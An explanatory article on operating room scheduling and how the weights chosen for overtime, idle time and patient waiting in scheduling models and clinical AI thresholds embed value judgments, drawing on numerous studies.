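# Operating room scheduling and the value choices built into clinical AI

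## How operating rooms are scheduled

Operating room scheduling means deciding which patients have surgery on which day, in which room, at what hour and for how long. An operating room (OR) is a staffed room for surgery. A case is one patient's operation, from entering the room to leaving it. Gür and Eren (2018), in *Application of Operational Research Techniques in Operating Room Scheduling Problems*, attributed two-thirds of hospital income and about 40% of hospital expenses to operating rooms.

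Nobody knows exactly how long a case will last, and the team has to finish it once it has begun. *Event-based knowledge elicitation of operating room management decision-making* (Dexter, Wachtel and Epstein, 2011) compared surgery to an airplane flight, which cannot stop in the middle and resume the next day. A case that runs long therefore delays every later patient in the same room, keeps the staff past closing time, or both.

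A schedule results from five decisions: how many rooms to staff, how to divide their hours among surgeons, how many minutes to book for each case, which day to schedule each case and in what order, and when to offer unfilled hours to someone else. Managers, surgeons and booking staff share these decisions. Software helps with forecasts, and an automated scheduler also proposes or sets the bookings.

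### Elective, urgent and emergency cases

An elective case is one the hospital can plan well ahead. The surgery may still be necessary, as with much cancer surgery. An emergency case has to start as soon as possible. In *Operating room planning and scheduling*, Cardoen, Demeulemeester and Beliën place urgent cases between the two, where the patient needs surgery soon but is stable enough to wait a short time.

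Hospitals and researchers draw the lines between urgency categories differently. The hospital studied in *Simulation-based evaluation of operating room management policies* had a single urgent class, although some patients in it needed surgery within six hours of arrival and others within 24. Staff handled the two groups differently, and the paper's model splits them into separate classes. *Evaluating quality of colorectal cancer surgery across elective and emergency health systems*, which covers 95 countries, uses a single cutoff, counting surgery within 48 hours of the decision to operate as an emergency. A patient operated on 40 hours after that decision is an emergency by this definition but would have missed both of the first hospital's urgent deadlines.

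The mix of emergency and elective surgeries also varies a lot between hospitals. At the Isala Clinics, a Dutch hospital, 354 of 1,168 surgeries (30%) over 27 days were emergencies (van Essen, Hurink and colleagues, 2012, *Decision support system for the operating room rescheduling problem*). At a Philadelphia hospital, 93% of cases were elective (Rosenthal, Perron and colleagues, 2026, *Development and Evaluation of an Operative Case Length Prediction Model*).

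A hospital can keep a room free for unplanned cases or leave some slack in all of its elective rooms, and the evidence on which is better is mixed. Cardoen and colleagues cite a simulation in which spreading the slack got emergency patients into surgery faster, with less overtime. Sandbaek, Helgheim and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of changed management policies on operating room efficiency*, studied a Norwegian hospital that set rooms aside for unplanned surgery. Case time rose by 7.1% with no increase in out-of-hours work, and the hospital did slightly more elective surgery in three fewer elective rooms. This evidence has the advantage of coming from real operating days, but the hospital also introduced new urgency classes and a new booking system in the same period, so the gains cannot all be attributed to the reserved rooms.

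### Staffing the rooms and dividing the hours

Managers decide well in advance how many rooms to staff on each weekday. Dexter and colleagues calculate the number from past records. For each surgical service, usually a specialty, they add up the hours of its elective cases and of the turnovers between them, when staff clean the room and set it up again. For each possible number of rooms, starting at zero, they then work out how many hours would stand empty and how many would run past the allotted time. They assume that an hour over costs one and a half times as much as an hour empty, and they choose the number with the lowest total cost. On that assumption, a service with less than 5.6 hours of work on an average Tuesday gets no room of its own that day, and its surgeons book into a shared pool, first come, first served.

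This kind of planning can use machine learning to forecast demand. *Artificial Intelligence in Operating Room Management* (Bellini, Russo and colleagues, 2024) reviews 22 studies, including one from Australia whose models predicted daily demand for surgery with about 90% accuracy.

Once the rooms have staff, the hospital decides how to allocate their hours. Under block scheduling, it assigns hours in advance to a surgeon, a group or a specialty, usually in a timetable that repeats every week or month. The holder books patients into these hours, called block time. *A Bilevel Approach to Integrated Surgeon Scheduling and Surgery Planning* (2025) gives an example with blocks from two hours to a full eight-hour day. Under open scheduling, surgeons can choose any workday for their cases. *Solving Operating Room Scheduling Problem Using Artificial Bee Colony Algorithm* is set under this system.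 Many hospitals combine the two, with blocks for the busy services and open time for everyone else.

A block lets a surgeon plan clinics, travel and patients' dates around a fixed day, but other surgeons cannot book those hours. The trade publication OR Manager describes monitoring and adjusting blocks as one of the most sensitive issues for leaders of surgical departments. The algorithm in *Allocating operating room block time using historical caseload variability* uses past variation in each surgeon's caseload to adjust existing blocks or propose a block for a surgeon who has none. Using data from a large health-care provider, its developers calculated a saving of more than 2,900 OR hours.

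### Booking the minutes, the day and the order

Booked time is the number of minutes a hospital reserves for a case in advance. Hospitals have no standard way to estimate it. Some rely on the surgeon or the surgeon's scheduling assistant, and others use averages that the electronic records system computes from past cases. Case lengths vary widely. In the Philadelphia data, the median case took 142 minutes, and the middle half took between 89 and 226.

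Rosenthal and colleagues trained a machine learning model on 46,767 of these cases and tested it on 8,728 later ones. The averages in the records system differed from the actual length by a mean of 51.8 minutes. The model's predictions were off by 39.6 minutes, which is a solid improvement but still a large error. About a fifth of the cases had no usable history.

Hospitals usually choose a patient's surgery date in one step and the room and start time in another. The date determines the list wait, the weeks or months before surgery. The patient's place in the order determines much of the day wait, the minutes or hours spent waiting on the day of surgery. Hospitals put one patient ahead of another for many reasons. In their research on an outpatient surgery center, Cardoen and colleagues tried to schedule children as early in the day as possible and patients who lived far away after a certain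 hour. *Applying the Model for Assessing the Value of AI (MAS-AI) Framework* describes a scheduling tool, developed at the university hospital in Parma, that combines patients' clinical histories with data on surgical timings and length of stay after surgery.

Once the day begins, the schedule starts to need changes, and someone at a control desk has to move cases, hold them or call for the next patient. People seem to make these decisions badly. Dexter and colleagues cite earlier research in which anesthesiologists and nurses did worse than random guessing when deciding whether to move a case in simulated scenarios. That research judged the decisions by OR efficiency, though, which counts only the hours that rooms are empty and the hours that they run over schedule.

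Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intraday Operating Rooms Scheduling under Uncertainty*, trained software for this job by trial and error on simulated days. The software gained points for every patient who had surgery and lost points for overtime and for delay, with the delay penalty rising with the square of the wait. It did better than six simple rules of thumb in a simulated suite of six rooms. The simulation treated all rooms as alike and had no explicit limits on staff, which often prevent a case from being moved in a real hospital.

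### Releasing unused time

Release means giving up unused block time so that others can book it. The deadline for release is commonly a fixed number of days before surgery. OR Manager once published a list of suggested deadlines, and the expert who supplied them said they "are what surgeons are typically happy with."

Dexter and colleagues object that services fill their time at very different speeds. At one hospital, the median gap between booking a case and performing it ranged from two days to 27, depending on the service. Eye surgeons there booked outpatients weeks ahead and heart surgeons only a few days ahead, so a one-week deadline would take away hours the heart surgeons were about to need. Dexter and colleagues prefer a rule with no deadline. When a service has filled its own time and has another case to book, it uses the time of the service with the most unfilled hours. In their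 example, general surgery has nine hours booked in its room and wants to add a case, while orthopedics has six hours booked and pain medicine has three. Pain medicine gives up the time if the case can safely be done in its room.

A computer can apply that rule using little more than each service's allotted and booked hours. It is harder to predict which booked cases will be cancelled, freeing up time at a late stage. Bellini and colleagues describe a study of 5,125 urology cases in China in which the best model scored about 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

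### What each party wants

Patients want surgery soon and at the time the hospital gave them. When van Essen and colleagues surveyed the Isala Clinics, they found that patients disliked starting earlier than planned and disliked starting later even more. The wards also preferred the planned time, since any change adds to their work. The OR assistants wanted only to avoid overtime. The recovery department wanted a steady flow of patients, and the radiology technicians wanted to finish early and return to their own department. When the researchers varied the importance of each group, they found that the interests of patients, wards and OR assistants conflicted with those of recovery, radiology, pathology and logistics.

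That model represents surgeons and anesthesiologists only through limits on what they can physically do. A surgeon stays in one room, and an anesthesiologist who covers several rooms cannot put two patients to sleep at once. In practice, surgeons also want OR time on days that suit them and short gaps between cases, while anesthesiologists, like nurses, want rooms to close on time. *Operating Room Performance Optimization Metrics* (Schouten, Flipse and colleagues, 2023), a systematic review, concluded that studies of OR optimization largely ignore staff well-being.

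Managers watch utilization, the share of available time that surgeons use, because they pay for the room even when it is empty. Ashrafi, Maggard-Gibbons and Childers found in *Costs, Charges, and Revenue of Hospital Operating Rooms in California* (2026) that an OR minute cost California hospitals $57.71 on average in fiscal year 2022, 54% more than in 2014. The hospitals took in $66.31 for the same minute. Shortening surgery by a minute saves less than the average cost of that minute. In *Understanding Costs of Care in the Operating Room* (2018), Childers and Maggard-Gibbons put the 2014 cost at $36 to $37 a minute and traced almost half of it to overheads such as security, which a shorter case does not reduce. Figures from elsewhere may cover much less. The €5.63 per minute that *How much does 1 min in the operating room* gives for a German university hospital covers only staff pay.

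Insurers and other payers that pay for each service spend more when hospitals do more surgery. If they instead pay a fixed sum for the whole surgical episode, the hospital bears the cost of a slow or late room.

Dexter and colleagues deal with such conflicts by ranking the goals: safety first, then access to OR time, then OR efficiency, and last the patient's wait on the day of surgery. In one of their scenarios, two rooms will both be ready for the next patient in 45 minutes. OR 1 is half an hour ahead of schedule, but its list will run until 7 PM, two hours past closing. OR 13 is half an hour behind and should finish at 5 PM, on time. Under the ranking, staff should prepare the OR 1 patient first, because avoiding overtime comes before shortening a wait, even though the OR 13 patient is already late. Managers at all three hospitals in the group's latest assessments said they did not work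 this way. Dexter and colleagues count that as a deficiency, but the managers may have cared more about the late patient than the ranking allows, and van Essen and colleagues criticize the ranking on this point.

### Adding a fourth case

An automated scheduler needs these preferences expressed as numbers. In van Essen and colleagues' system, for example, some requirements are constraints, which a schedule must always meet. Each room holds one patient at a time, and a patient with a medical deadline must start before it. The other preferences go into the objective function, a formula whose value the software tries to minimize (or, in other systems, maximize). It adds up penalty points for moving a patient's start, overtime, crowding in the recovery department and so on. Each type of penalty has a weight, which sets how much one unit of it adds to the total.

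Suppose a room is open for eight hours, from 8:00 to 16:00, with three cases booked at 90, 120 and 90 minutes and half an hour for turnover between cases. The last patient should leave at 14:00. If a fourth patient needs 90 minutes, her case would end at exactly 16:00 after one more turnover.

If two of the first three cases each run 40 minutes over, about the average error of the Philadelphia model, the fourth patient leaves the room at 17:20. Without her, the room would have closed at 15:20 even with those delays. Adding her takes her off the waiting list and benefits her surgeon. The hospital earns a fee for a case in a room whose staff it is already paying. The nurses and the anesthesiologist risk going home 80 minutes late, and an urgent patient who arrives at noon loses a gap in the schedule that might have been useful. If the earlier cases run over, the manager may also cancel the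 fourth patient's operation at 15:20 and send her home.

Suppose that the good day and the bad day are equally likely, and that the objective function counts only overtime and idle time at the end of the day. Without her, the room is idle for 120 minutes on the good day and 40 on the bad one, an average of 80. With her, there is no overtime on the good day and 80 minutes on the bad one, an average of 40. The schedule with four cases therefore scores better if a minute of overtime weighs less than two idle minutes. Dexter and colleagues use a factor of one and a half, which means she gets her surgery. A nurse who has to collect a child might think a factor of three reasonable, and the patient would then be left out. The objective function doesn't count her weeks on the waiting list. If the hospital gave them a weight, the break-even point would rise above two.

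## How a scheduling model weighs overtime, idle time and waiting

Two terms, overtime and idle time, decided whether the fourth patient got her surgery. A fuller objective function adds a third, for patients' waiting:

total cost = (overtime weight × overtime) + (idle weight × idle time) + (waiting weight × waiting time)

Because case lengths are uncertain, the automated scheduler usually works out this total for many simulated days and minimizes the average.

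*Stochastic Optimization Approaches for an Operating Room and Anesthesiologist Scheduling Problem* (Tsang, Shehadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a fuller model, built with a health system in New York. The software determines which rooms to open, which on-call anesthesiologists to call in, who takes each case, and when it starts. Opening a room adds 900 to the total, and calling in an anesthesiologist adds 1,000. Each hour of overtime adds 450 for a room and 150 for an anesthesiologist, and each hour a patient waits adds 200. Each idle hour adds 300 for a room and 100 for an anesthesiologist in one version of the model, and nothing in another.

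Overtime is the time a room runs or a person works after the planned end of the day. The hospital pays for it, and the staff lose their evening. Idle time, which worries managers most, is staffed time with no case under way. In this model, waiting means only the time between a patient's scheduled and actual start on the day of surgery, not her weeks on the list.

These numbers change whether the fourth patient gets surgery that day. Leaving her out means 80 idle minutes on average, which add 400 to the total. Including her means 40 minutes of room overtime on average, which add 300, so on those two terms she gets her surgery. But on the bad day she also starts 80 minutes late, which adds 267, or 133 when averaged with the good day. The other patients wait equally long either way, so including her adds 433 and leaving her out adds 400, and the software leaves her out. The waiting term is meant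 to protect patients from delays, but here it keeps her from having surgery that day because she could start 80 minutes late.

Penalizing the weeks patients spend on the waiting list can also backfire. The model in *Operating room planning with pooling downstream beds among specialties* (2026) has one penalty for waiting and another for postponing a patient. When the researchers raised the waiting penalty, the model postponed some patients, because postponing them now added less to the total penalty than treating them after a long wait.

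### Which goals researchers count

Cardoen and colleagues sorted papers published from 2000 onward by the goals they measure. Their table lists 45 papers for OR overtime, 28 for patients' waiting, 26 for unused OR time and only five for surgeons' waiting.

*Scheduling operating rooms*, by Samudra, Van Riet and colleagues, reviews the goals used in 216 technical papers from 2000 to 2014. Overtime appears in 44% of them, patients' waiting in 28% and unused OR time in 20%. Financial goals and the number of patients treated each appear in 12%. Mathematical programming is the most popular method, and more than two-thirds of the papers that use it pursue several goals at once. The usual way to combine goals is a weighted sum.

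Neither review has a category for equity. *A comprehensive review on operating room scheduling and optimization* (Al Amin, Baldacci and Kayvanfar, 2025), which covers 260 documents from 2000 to 2023, doesn't have one either. Its list of goals includes more cases, greater use of OR time, lower costs, less overtime, fewer beds and fewer moves by surgeons between rooms. The list also includes "satisfaction" but doesn't specify whose.

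Some studies do consider fairness, even though the reviews have no category for it. Samudra and colleagues mention one paper on sharing the workload fairly among departments and another on evening out the queues of different specialties. They also describe scoring systems that rank patients by urgency and time already waited, which many people would call a kind of fairness. But these goals are scattered under headings such as "leveling" and "preferences," and none of the three reviews tracks fairness between groups of patients.

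Researchers also seem to choose some goals out of habit. Samudra and colleagues tested whether the choice of goal depends on the problem a paper addresses, such as picking a date for a patient or dividing hours among specialties. They found no significant relationship for five of nine goals, including overtime and patient waiting time.

A scheduling goal can be wrong for its setting. Samudra and colleagues give the example of average waiting time when some patients need a hip replacement and others have metastatic cancer. A schedule can reduce the average by treating the hip patients sooner while seriously harming the cancer patients. Overtime has a different problem, because hospitals avoid much of it on the day by moving or cancelling cases. A model that cannot do either predicts something closer to the number of cancellations than to real overtime.

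### Where the weights come from

Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* that researchers in healthcare and other fields often choose weights informally and then treat them as fixed.

Tsang and colleagues are open about where their cost weights came from. They took the overtime costs from an earlier paper and the ratio of overtime to idle time, 1.5, from another. They found "no gold standard" for waiting. Previous studies had weighted an hour of overtime 1.25 to 3 times as heavily as an hour of a patient's waiting, so they picked 2.25. They gave every patient the same waiting cost, as most studies do, and cited an earlier author's explanation that managers lack the data to set different ones. That excuse is reasonable, but with equal costs, an hour's delay for a frightened child still counts the same as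 one for an adult having a minor procedure.

*A Robust Chance Constrained Approach to Surgery Scheduling* (Caserta, García Romero and Vaquero, 2026) uses different weights. In its synthetic tests, a minute of room overtime counts as much as three idle minutes, and a minute of surgeon overtime as much as one and a half. For the fourth patient, the break-even ratio was two when only overtime and idle time counted, so she would be scheduled under the ratio in Tsang and colleagues' paper but not under the one in Caserta and colleagues' paper.

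For part of the formula, the weights are just costs that accountants can measure, so a hospital manager could rightly object that there is nothing to choose. For example, whether to open a sixth room or pay overtime in five is mostly a question about wages, which the hospital pays either way.

Idle time is harder to price. Staff on a fixed shift earn the same whether or not a case is under way, so an idle minute adds nothing to that day's wage bill. Valued at the California average, that minute costs $57.71. If it displaces a paying case, the hospital loses about $66 in revenue, less the cost of the supplies the case would have used. Each of these figures is defensible, and they lead to different schedules. The cost of overtime is uncertain too. Caserta and colleagues use $22, $60 and $80 a minute as alternatives, all based on an overtime rate of 1.5 to 1.75 times regular cost. Their weight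 of three is about double that rate, so the rest must represent something other than wages, perhaps tired staff or disruption elsewhere in the hospital.

Leaving patients' waiting time out of the formula is also a choice, even though nobody bills the hospital for it. Tsang and colleagues showed this with an earlier model that counted only the cost of rooms and anesthesiologists and their overtime. They proved that, because the model has no penalty for waiting, its best solution is to schedule all of an anesthesiologist's patients for the start of the shift. The model produced this schedule in their test.

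Even a scheduling model built on complete financial accounts would set some priorities between patients. Samudra and colleagues describe a purely financial model that reserves operating room time for the patients who bring in the most revenue per hour of surgery. Under this rule, two people who need the same operation can have different access to it because their insurers pay different rates. A hospital that has to stay solvent may have a case for doing this, but it would need to give patients a better justification than the costs alone.

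### How many minutes to book

Choosing how much time to book for one case is the simplest example of weighing idle time against delay. If the hospital books too many minutes, the room stands idle after the case, but if it books too few, the case overruns and delays whatever comes next. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to order newspapers in the morning without knowing how many will sell.

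Suppose the hospital has booked Q minutes and is considering one more. If the case ends within Q minutes, the extra minute will be idle. If the case runs longer, the extra minute removes one minute of overrun. The extra minute is therefore worth booking as long as

P(length > Q) × cost of an overrun minute > P(length ≤ Q) × cost of an idle minute

As Q grows, the left side shrinks and the right side grows. The best booking is where they are equal, which gives

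P(length ≤ Q) = 1 / (1 + cost ratio)

The cost ratio is the cost of an idle minute divided by the cost of an overrun minute. If the two cost the same, the ratio is 1 and the hospital should book the median duration for that type of case, which half of those cases stay within. The more an overrun costs relative to idle time, the longer the booking should be.

Suppose a case has a median length of 120 minutes and its length follows a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve on which very long cases are more common than very short ones. If the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the length is 0.3, about two-thirds of these cases last between 89 and 162 minutes.

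If an overrun minute costs 1.75 times as much as an idle one, the top of the overtime range above, the cost ratio is 1/1.75, or 0.57. The rule gives 1/1.57, or 0.64, so the hospital should book the 64th percentile. That point lies 0.35 standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale, so the booking is 120 × e^(0.3 × 0.35), or about 133 minutes. If instead an idle minute costs 1.6 times as much as an overrun minute, the rule gives 1/2.6, or 0.38, so the hospital should book the 38th percentile, about 110 minutes.

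| What the hospital believes | Percentile | Booked time | Average idle time | Average overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An overrun minute costs 1.75 idle minutes | 64th | 133 min | 20 min | 12 min |
| Both cost the same | 50th | 120 min | 12 min | 18 min |
| An idle minute costs 1.6 overrun minutes | 38th | 110 min | 8 min | 23 min |

All three bookings are based on the same forecast. A surgeon who calls 110 minutes unrealistic and a manager who calls 133 wasteful may still agree on how long the case is likely to take.

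In a room open for a ten-hour (600-minute) day, four cases with half an hour between them need about 622 minutes at the longer booking and 530 at the shorter one. The first hospital therefore schedules three patients and the second schedules four. Even if the second hospital starts each case as soon as the room is ready, its staff will go home late on more than four days in ten.

The rule treats every overrun minute as equally bad, although the third hour of overtime is probably worse than the first ten minutes. It also applies to one case at a time, while an early overrun can delay every later patient in the room. And it assumes that the next case cannot start early. If the next patient and surgeon are ready, a case that ends early leaves less idle time than the table shows, so a longer booking has less of a downside. Researchers can also use the rule to infer from a hospital's bookings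 how heavily it weighs overtime against idle time.

### Weights, rankings, limits and frontiers

In a weighted sum, a large enough improvement in one measure can make up for any decline in another. The software will assign one nurse three hours of overtime if doing so saves enough idle time. Hospitals that find this unacceptable can state their priorities in other ways.

A scheduling model can rank its goals in a strict order, so that a lower goal matters only when schedules tie on every higher one. Dexter and colleagues propose such a ranking, in which OR efficiency comes before the patient's wait on the day. Suppose one schedule has ten minutes of overtime and 20 minutes of waiting, and another has nine minutes of overtime and five hours of waiting. If overtime comes first, the strict order picks the second schedule to save one minute of overtime. With the weights of Tsang and colleagues,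 where a lower total is better, the first schedule scores 142 and the second 1,068. A strict order is easy to explain to staff at a control desk, and nobody has to decide how many minutes of waiting equal a minute of overtime. However, it can accept huge losses on lower goals for a small gain on the top one.

A model can also turn a goal into a constraint. For example, Samudra and colleagues suggest capping overtime at two hours instead of minimizing it. A cap protects staff from the extreme cases that a weighted sum allows, but the software then accepts 120 minutes of overtime and rejects 121, whatever the extra minute would achieve. A cap also contains a hidden weight. If it forbids one more minute of overtime that would save five idle minutes, the hospital is acting as if avoiding that minute of overtime mattered more than avoiding the five idle ones. Many models combine methods. In their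 synthetic tests, Caserta and colleagues weight overtime and also cap it at 120 minutes per room and 60 per surgeon each day.

A hospital can also ask for a range of schedules before choosing weights. The efficient frontier is the set of schedules in which no goal can be improved without making another worse. The three bookings in the table above lie on the frontier for that case. Booking 133 minutes instead of 110 reduces average overrun by about 11 minutes and adds about 12 minutes of average idle time.

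Finding the frontier is useful because it eliminates bad schedules. If one schedule has more overtime, idle time and waiting than another, nobody who cares about those three things has a reason to prefer it. But finding the frontier doesn't settle which of the remaining schedules the hospital should use. As Boresta and colleagues explain, any two points on it involve a trade-off, so choosing between them requires information about preferences. Better mathematics can locate the frontier more precisely, but it can't supply those preferences. The frontier also depends on which goals someone chose to plot. If it covers only overtime and idle time, a schedule that spares patients long delays may look bad because waiting isn't counted.

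Weights and frontiers can disagree about compromises. Suppose a hospital has three possible schedules:

- A has no overtime and 100 idle minutes.
- B has 60 minutes of each.
- C has 100 minutes of overtime and no idle time.

None of the three schedules is better than another on both overtime and idle time, so all three are on the frontier. But software that uses a weighted sum would never propose B. B beats A only if an overtime minute weighs less than two-thirds of an idle minute, and it beats C only if an overtime minute weighs more than one and a half idle minutes. No pair of weights meets both conditions. A committee might well choose B anyway, as the fairest split between staff and management.

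### How schedules shift with costs and risk limits

When Tsang and colleagues added a cost for idle rooms to their model, the software opened fewer rooms. When they raised the cost of waiting from 100 to 400 an hour, the version of the model that minimizes average cost gave more time to every case in a room except the last. That protects later patients from delays but leaves less time at the end of the day. Raising the cost of anesthesiologists' overtime had the opposite effect, with less time for the early cases and more for the last.

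Their most striking result came from heart surgery, where the New York health system wanted to know how many cases to schedule in five rooms, each open for 480 minutes, when the average case takes 384. With a profit of 2,000 or 2,500 per case, the software scheduled five patients, one per room. When the profit rose 20%, from 2,500 to 3,000, the version that minimizes average cost scheduled ten. Patients then waited a total of 511 minutes and anesthesiologists worked 1,227 minutes of overtime, compared with no waiting and 26 minutes of overtime under the more cautious versions, which still scheduled five. The hospital staff working with the researchers said they preferred the less crowded schedule, so the weights in the formula did not match what they wanted.

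The cautious versions treat risk differently. One minimizes the average cost of the worst 5% of simulated days. Another, called distributionally robust, assumes the hospital knows only the average and range of each surgery's length, and prepares for the worst pattern that fits those facts. In one large test, switching from the ordinary version to a distributionally robust one cut patients' total waiting from 346 minutes to 2 but raised room overtime from 79 minutes to 215, even though the costs assigned to overtime and waiting stayed the same. The robust version did better when the forecasts were wrong. When surgery lengths varied much more widely than forecast, total waiting was 2,347 minutes under the ordinary version and 1,219 under the robust one.

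Caserta and colleagues set limits on risk directly. Their software gives each case its average length plus a buffer, and it chooses the buffer from a menu of eight risk levels. At the 5% level, for example, the chance that the case outlasts its booking is at most 5%. This kind of limit is a chance constraint. They calculate the buffer from the average and the standard deviation alone, with a formula that holds for every possible distribution:

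booked time = average + standard deviation × √((1 − risk) / risk)

This safety requires a much longer booking. The 120-minute case above has an average of about 126 minutes and a standard deviation of about 39. At 5% risk, the formula gives a booking of 293 minutes. If the hospital trusted the lognormal curve, 197 minutes would be enough. This seemingly technical choice changes the booking by 96 minutes, which shifts the balance between idle time and overruns.

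The software then adds up the risk for each day and weighs it against overtime and idle time. Caserta and colleagues call the weight on reliability an "exchange rate." They raised it in a simulated week with 50 surgeries in five rooms, using a version that tries to protect the worst day:

| Weight on reliability | Risk limit on the worst day | Planned room overtime | Planned surgeon overtime | Unbooked room time |
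|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 0 min | 16 min | 1,751 min |
| 1,000 | 46% | 1 min | 38 min | 1,709 min |
| 100,000 | 26% | 876 min | 888 min | 1,225 min |

The risk is an upper limit on the chance that at least one case that day runs longer than its booked time. Lowering it from 59% to 46% has almost no downside, and most hospitals would probably accept that change. The next reduction adds more than 28 hours of planned overtime a week, counting rooms and surgeons together, so a manager could reasonably refuse it.

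The researchers also had to decide whose risk to reduce. Minimizing the average risk across the week cut Friday's to 12%, because Friday had the fewest surgeries, but left Wednesday's at 33%. Minimizing the risk on the worst day brought every day to about 26%. Caserta and colleagues suggest using the average for hospitals that receive a fee for each service, and the worst day for those whose contracts penalize bad outcomes. A patient scheduled for Wednesday might not think her risk should depend on the hospital's contract.

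In a test on past data from a private hospital in Madrid, the method reduced average overtime from 597 to 347 minutes per test period of two to five days, and delayed surgeries from 7.9 to 0.1, compared with a schedule based on average surgery lengths. The simulation may exaggerate this improvement because it did not allow for staff moving or cancelling cases. Under the old method, the 95th-percentile delay was more than ten hours in rooms that are open for twelve, and real staff would have stepped in long before that. Buffers may still be a good idea in Madrid, but the seven reported measures leave out idle time, which is their main drawback. The model counts a buffer as part of the surgery, so a room that stands empty because a case finished early does not count as idle in the plan.

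### The same rule in diagnosis

The newsvendor rule also sets the alarm threshold of a diagnostic model. Suppose software estimates the probability that a patient on a ward has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the hospital has to decide how high the probability should be before an alarm goes off. If the probability is p, an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. The alarm should sound when the second is larger, which happens when

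p > 1 / (1 + cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm)

An idle minute corresponds to a false alarm, since the hospital prepared for something that did not happen, and an overrun minute corresponds to a miss. If a miss is 1.75 times as bad as a false alarm, the alert threshold is 36%. This matches the 133-minute booking, where the hospital stops adding minutes once the chance of an overrun has fallen to 36%. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the threshold falls to 5%. A developer who leaves the threshold at 50%, a common default in software, has treated a missed case of sepsis as no worse than an unnecessary visit from a nurse.

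The rule also has the same limits in both cases. It works only if the probabilities are accurate, and it assumes that every false alarm does the same amount of harm. The hundredth false alarm of a shift probably does more harm than the first, because by then the nurses have started to ignore the alarms.

Yu and colleagues discuss this kind of choice more broadly in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, a 2024 article in the New England Journal of Medicine. They argue that values enter clinical AI at many points, from the training data to the way people use the finished model. In one example, they asked GPT-4, a language model, about growth hormone for a short child. Its answers favored treatment when they told it to respond as the child's specialist and opposed it when they told it to respond as the insurer.

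Boresta and colleagues tested whether language models could supply the weights for scheduling at an outpatient clinic. They asked models playing an intake worker, a care provider and a scheduler to rate the importance of patients' waiting, idle time and overtime from 1 to 9. The ratings differed between roles and changed sensibly with conditions at the clinic. But when the models discussed their ratings, the differences between roles sometimes disappeared or reversed. Simply averaging the ratings preserved these differences.

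The models did worse in a second test, about an emergency department. They chose between pairs of plans that differed in waiting time and in the opening hours of a minor injuries unit, and their choices depended largely on which plan came first. The waiting times and opening hours helped to predict the choice in only two of six combinations of model and role. The researchers used models small enough to run on their own computers, so stronger models might be more consistent. But consistency would not make the weights right, and the study did not compare them with the preferences of real patients or staff.

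## What past bookings show about a hospital's priorities

A hospital may never have written down how many idle minutes it would accept to avoid a minute of overrun, but it made that choice each time it booked a case. Its records contain thousands of these bookings, so researchers can try to infer the weights from them.

Economists call this structural estimation. They start with a model of how someone decides, assume the person decides rationally, and look for the costs that would make the observed decisions the best ones. For surgery, the model is the newsvendor rule, which prescribes a shorter booking when the cost of idle time is higher.

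### Solving for the cost ratio

The researcher first estimates from past cases how likely each possible length was for a given case. The next step is to find the chance that this case would end within the Q minutes booked. If the booker followed the newsvendor rule, that chance equals 1 / (1 + cost ratio), and rearranging gives

cost ratio = P(length > Q) / P(length ≤ Q)

The implied cost ratio is the odds that the case overruns. The case in the earlier example has a median length of 120 minutes. If the hospital books 110 minutes, the case has a 61% chance of running over and a 39% chance of finishing in time, so the ratio is 61/39, or about 1.6. If the method is reliable, this hospital minds an idle minute more than an overrun minute.

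*Structural estimation of the Newsvendor model* (Olivares, Terwiesch and Cassorla, 2008) applied this reasoning to 258 cardiac cases, which four surgeons performed in one room that was open 11.5 hours a day. Two versions of the model gave median ratios of idle cost to overrun cost of 1.79 and 1.56. Even at the lower ratio, the hospital seemed to weigh an idle minute nearly 60% more heavily than an overrun minute. The raw data give a similar result, since 64% of the non-emergency cases ran over and 36% did not, a ratio of 1.78.

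This result is surprising. If overtime costs 1.5 to 1.75 times as much as regular time, the ratio should be between 0.57 and 0.67, and only 36% to 40% of cases should overrun. Either the hospital cared much more about empty rooms than its wage costs would justify, or something else was making the bookings short.

### Preference, error or understatement

The calculation assumes that the booker knew how long cases really take. When Olivares and colleagues assumed instead that the forecasts were 20% too short, the cost ratio fell to about 0.5, and the hospital seemed to mind overruns twice as much as idle time. They also fixed the ratio at 4/7, which makes one minute of overrun count as much as 1.75 idle minutes, and solved for the forecast implied by the bookings, which was about 85% of the true length.

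The 120-minute example shows why both readings fit. For a booker who follows the rule,

booked time = forecast median × e^(0.3 × z)

where 0.3 is the spread used earlier and z depends only on the cost ratio. The records supply the booked time. The forecast and the ratio are both unknown, and a single equation cannot determine the two of them. Each row of this table leads to the same booking of 110 minutes:

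| Booker's forecast of the median | Error in the forecast | Cost ratio that makes 110 minutes the best booking |
|---|---|---|
| 120 min | none | 1.6 |
| 110 min | 8% short | 1.0 |
| 99 min | 17% short | 0.57 |
| 96 min | 20% short | 0.48 |

Collecting more bookings would not help, because even a million would fit every row of the table equally well. The table also leaves out the possibility that the booker misjudges how much lengths vary. If the booker has the right median but thinks lengths vary half as much as they do, a booking of 110 minutes implies a ratio of about 2.6.

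A third explanation is that the booker forecasts correctly but requests a different amount of time. Suppose a surgeon expects an operation to take 120 minutes and agrees with the nurses that overruns are worse than idle time. By the rule, she should reserve 133 minutes, but she asks for 110 because a longer booking would push her patient to another day. Applied to her booking, the formula gives a ratio of 1.6, which neither she nor anyone else at the hospital thinks is right. Other studies have direct evidence of such understatement, but in the booking records it looks the same as an honest mistake.

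In the cardiac data, 54% of emergencies overran, compared with 64% of other cases, and the estimated forecasting bias for emergencies was close to zero. An emergency patient gets a room however long the case is likely to take, so nobody gains by understating its length. If surgeons were simply optimistic, their emergency bookings should have been short too. The pattern therefore suggests that deliberate understatement explains at least part of the gap. With the spread in the example, cutting the forecast by about 7% is enough to raise the overrun rate from 54% to 64%.

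This evidence is weak, though. Even if the 258 cases had been split evenly between emergencies and other cases, which would give the most precise comparison, chance alone would produce a ten-point gap about one time in ten. Emergencies also differ in other ways, and the hospital may have booked extra time for them because it had different reasons to worry about an overrun.

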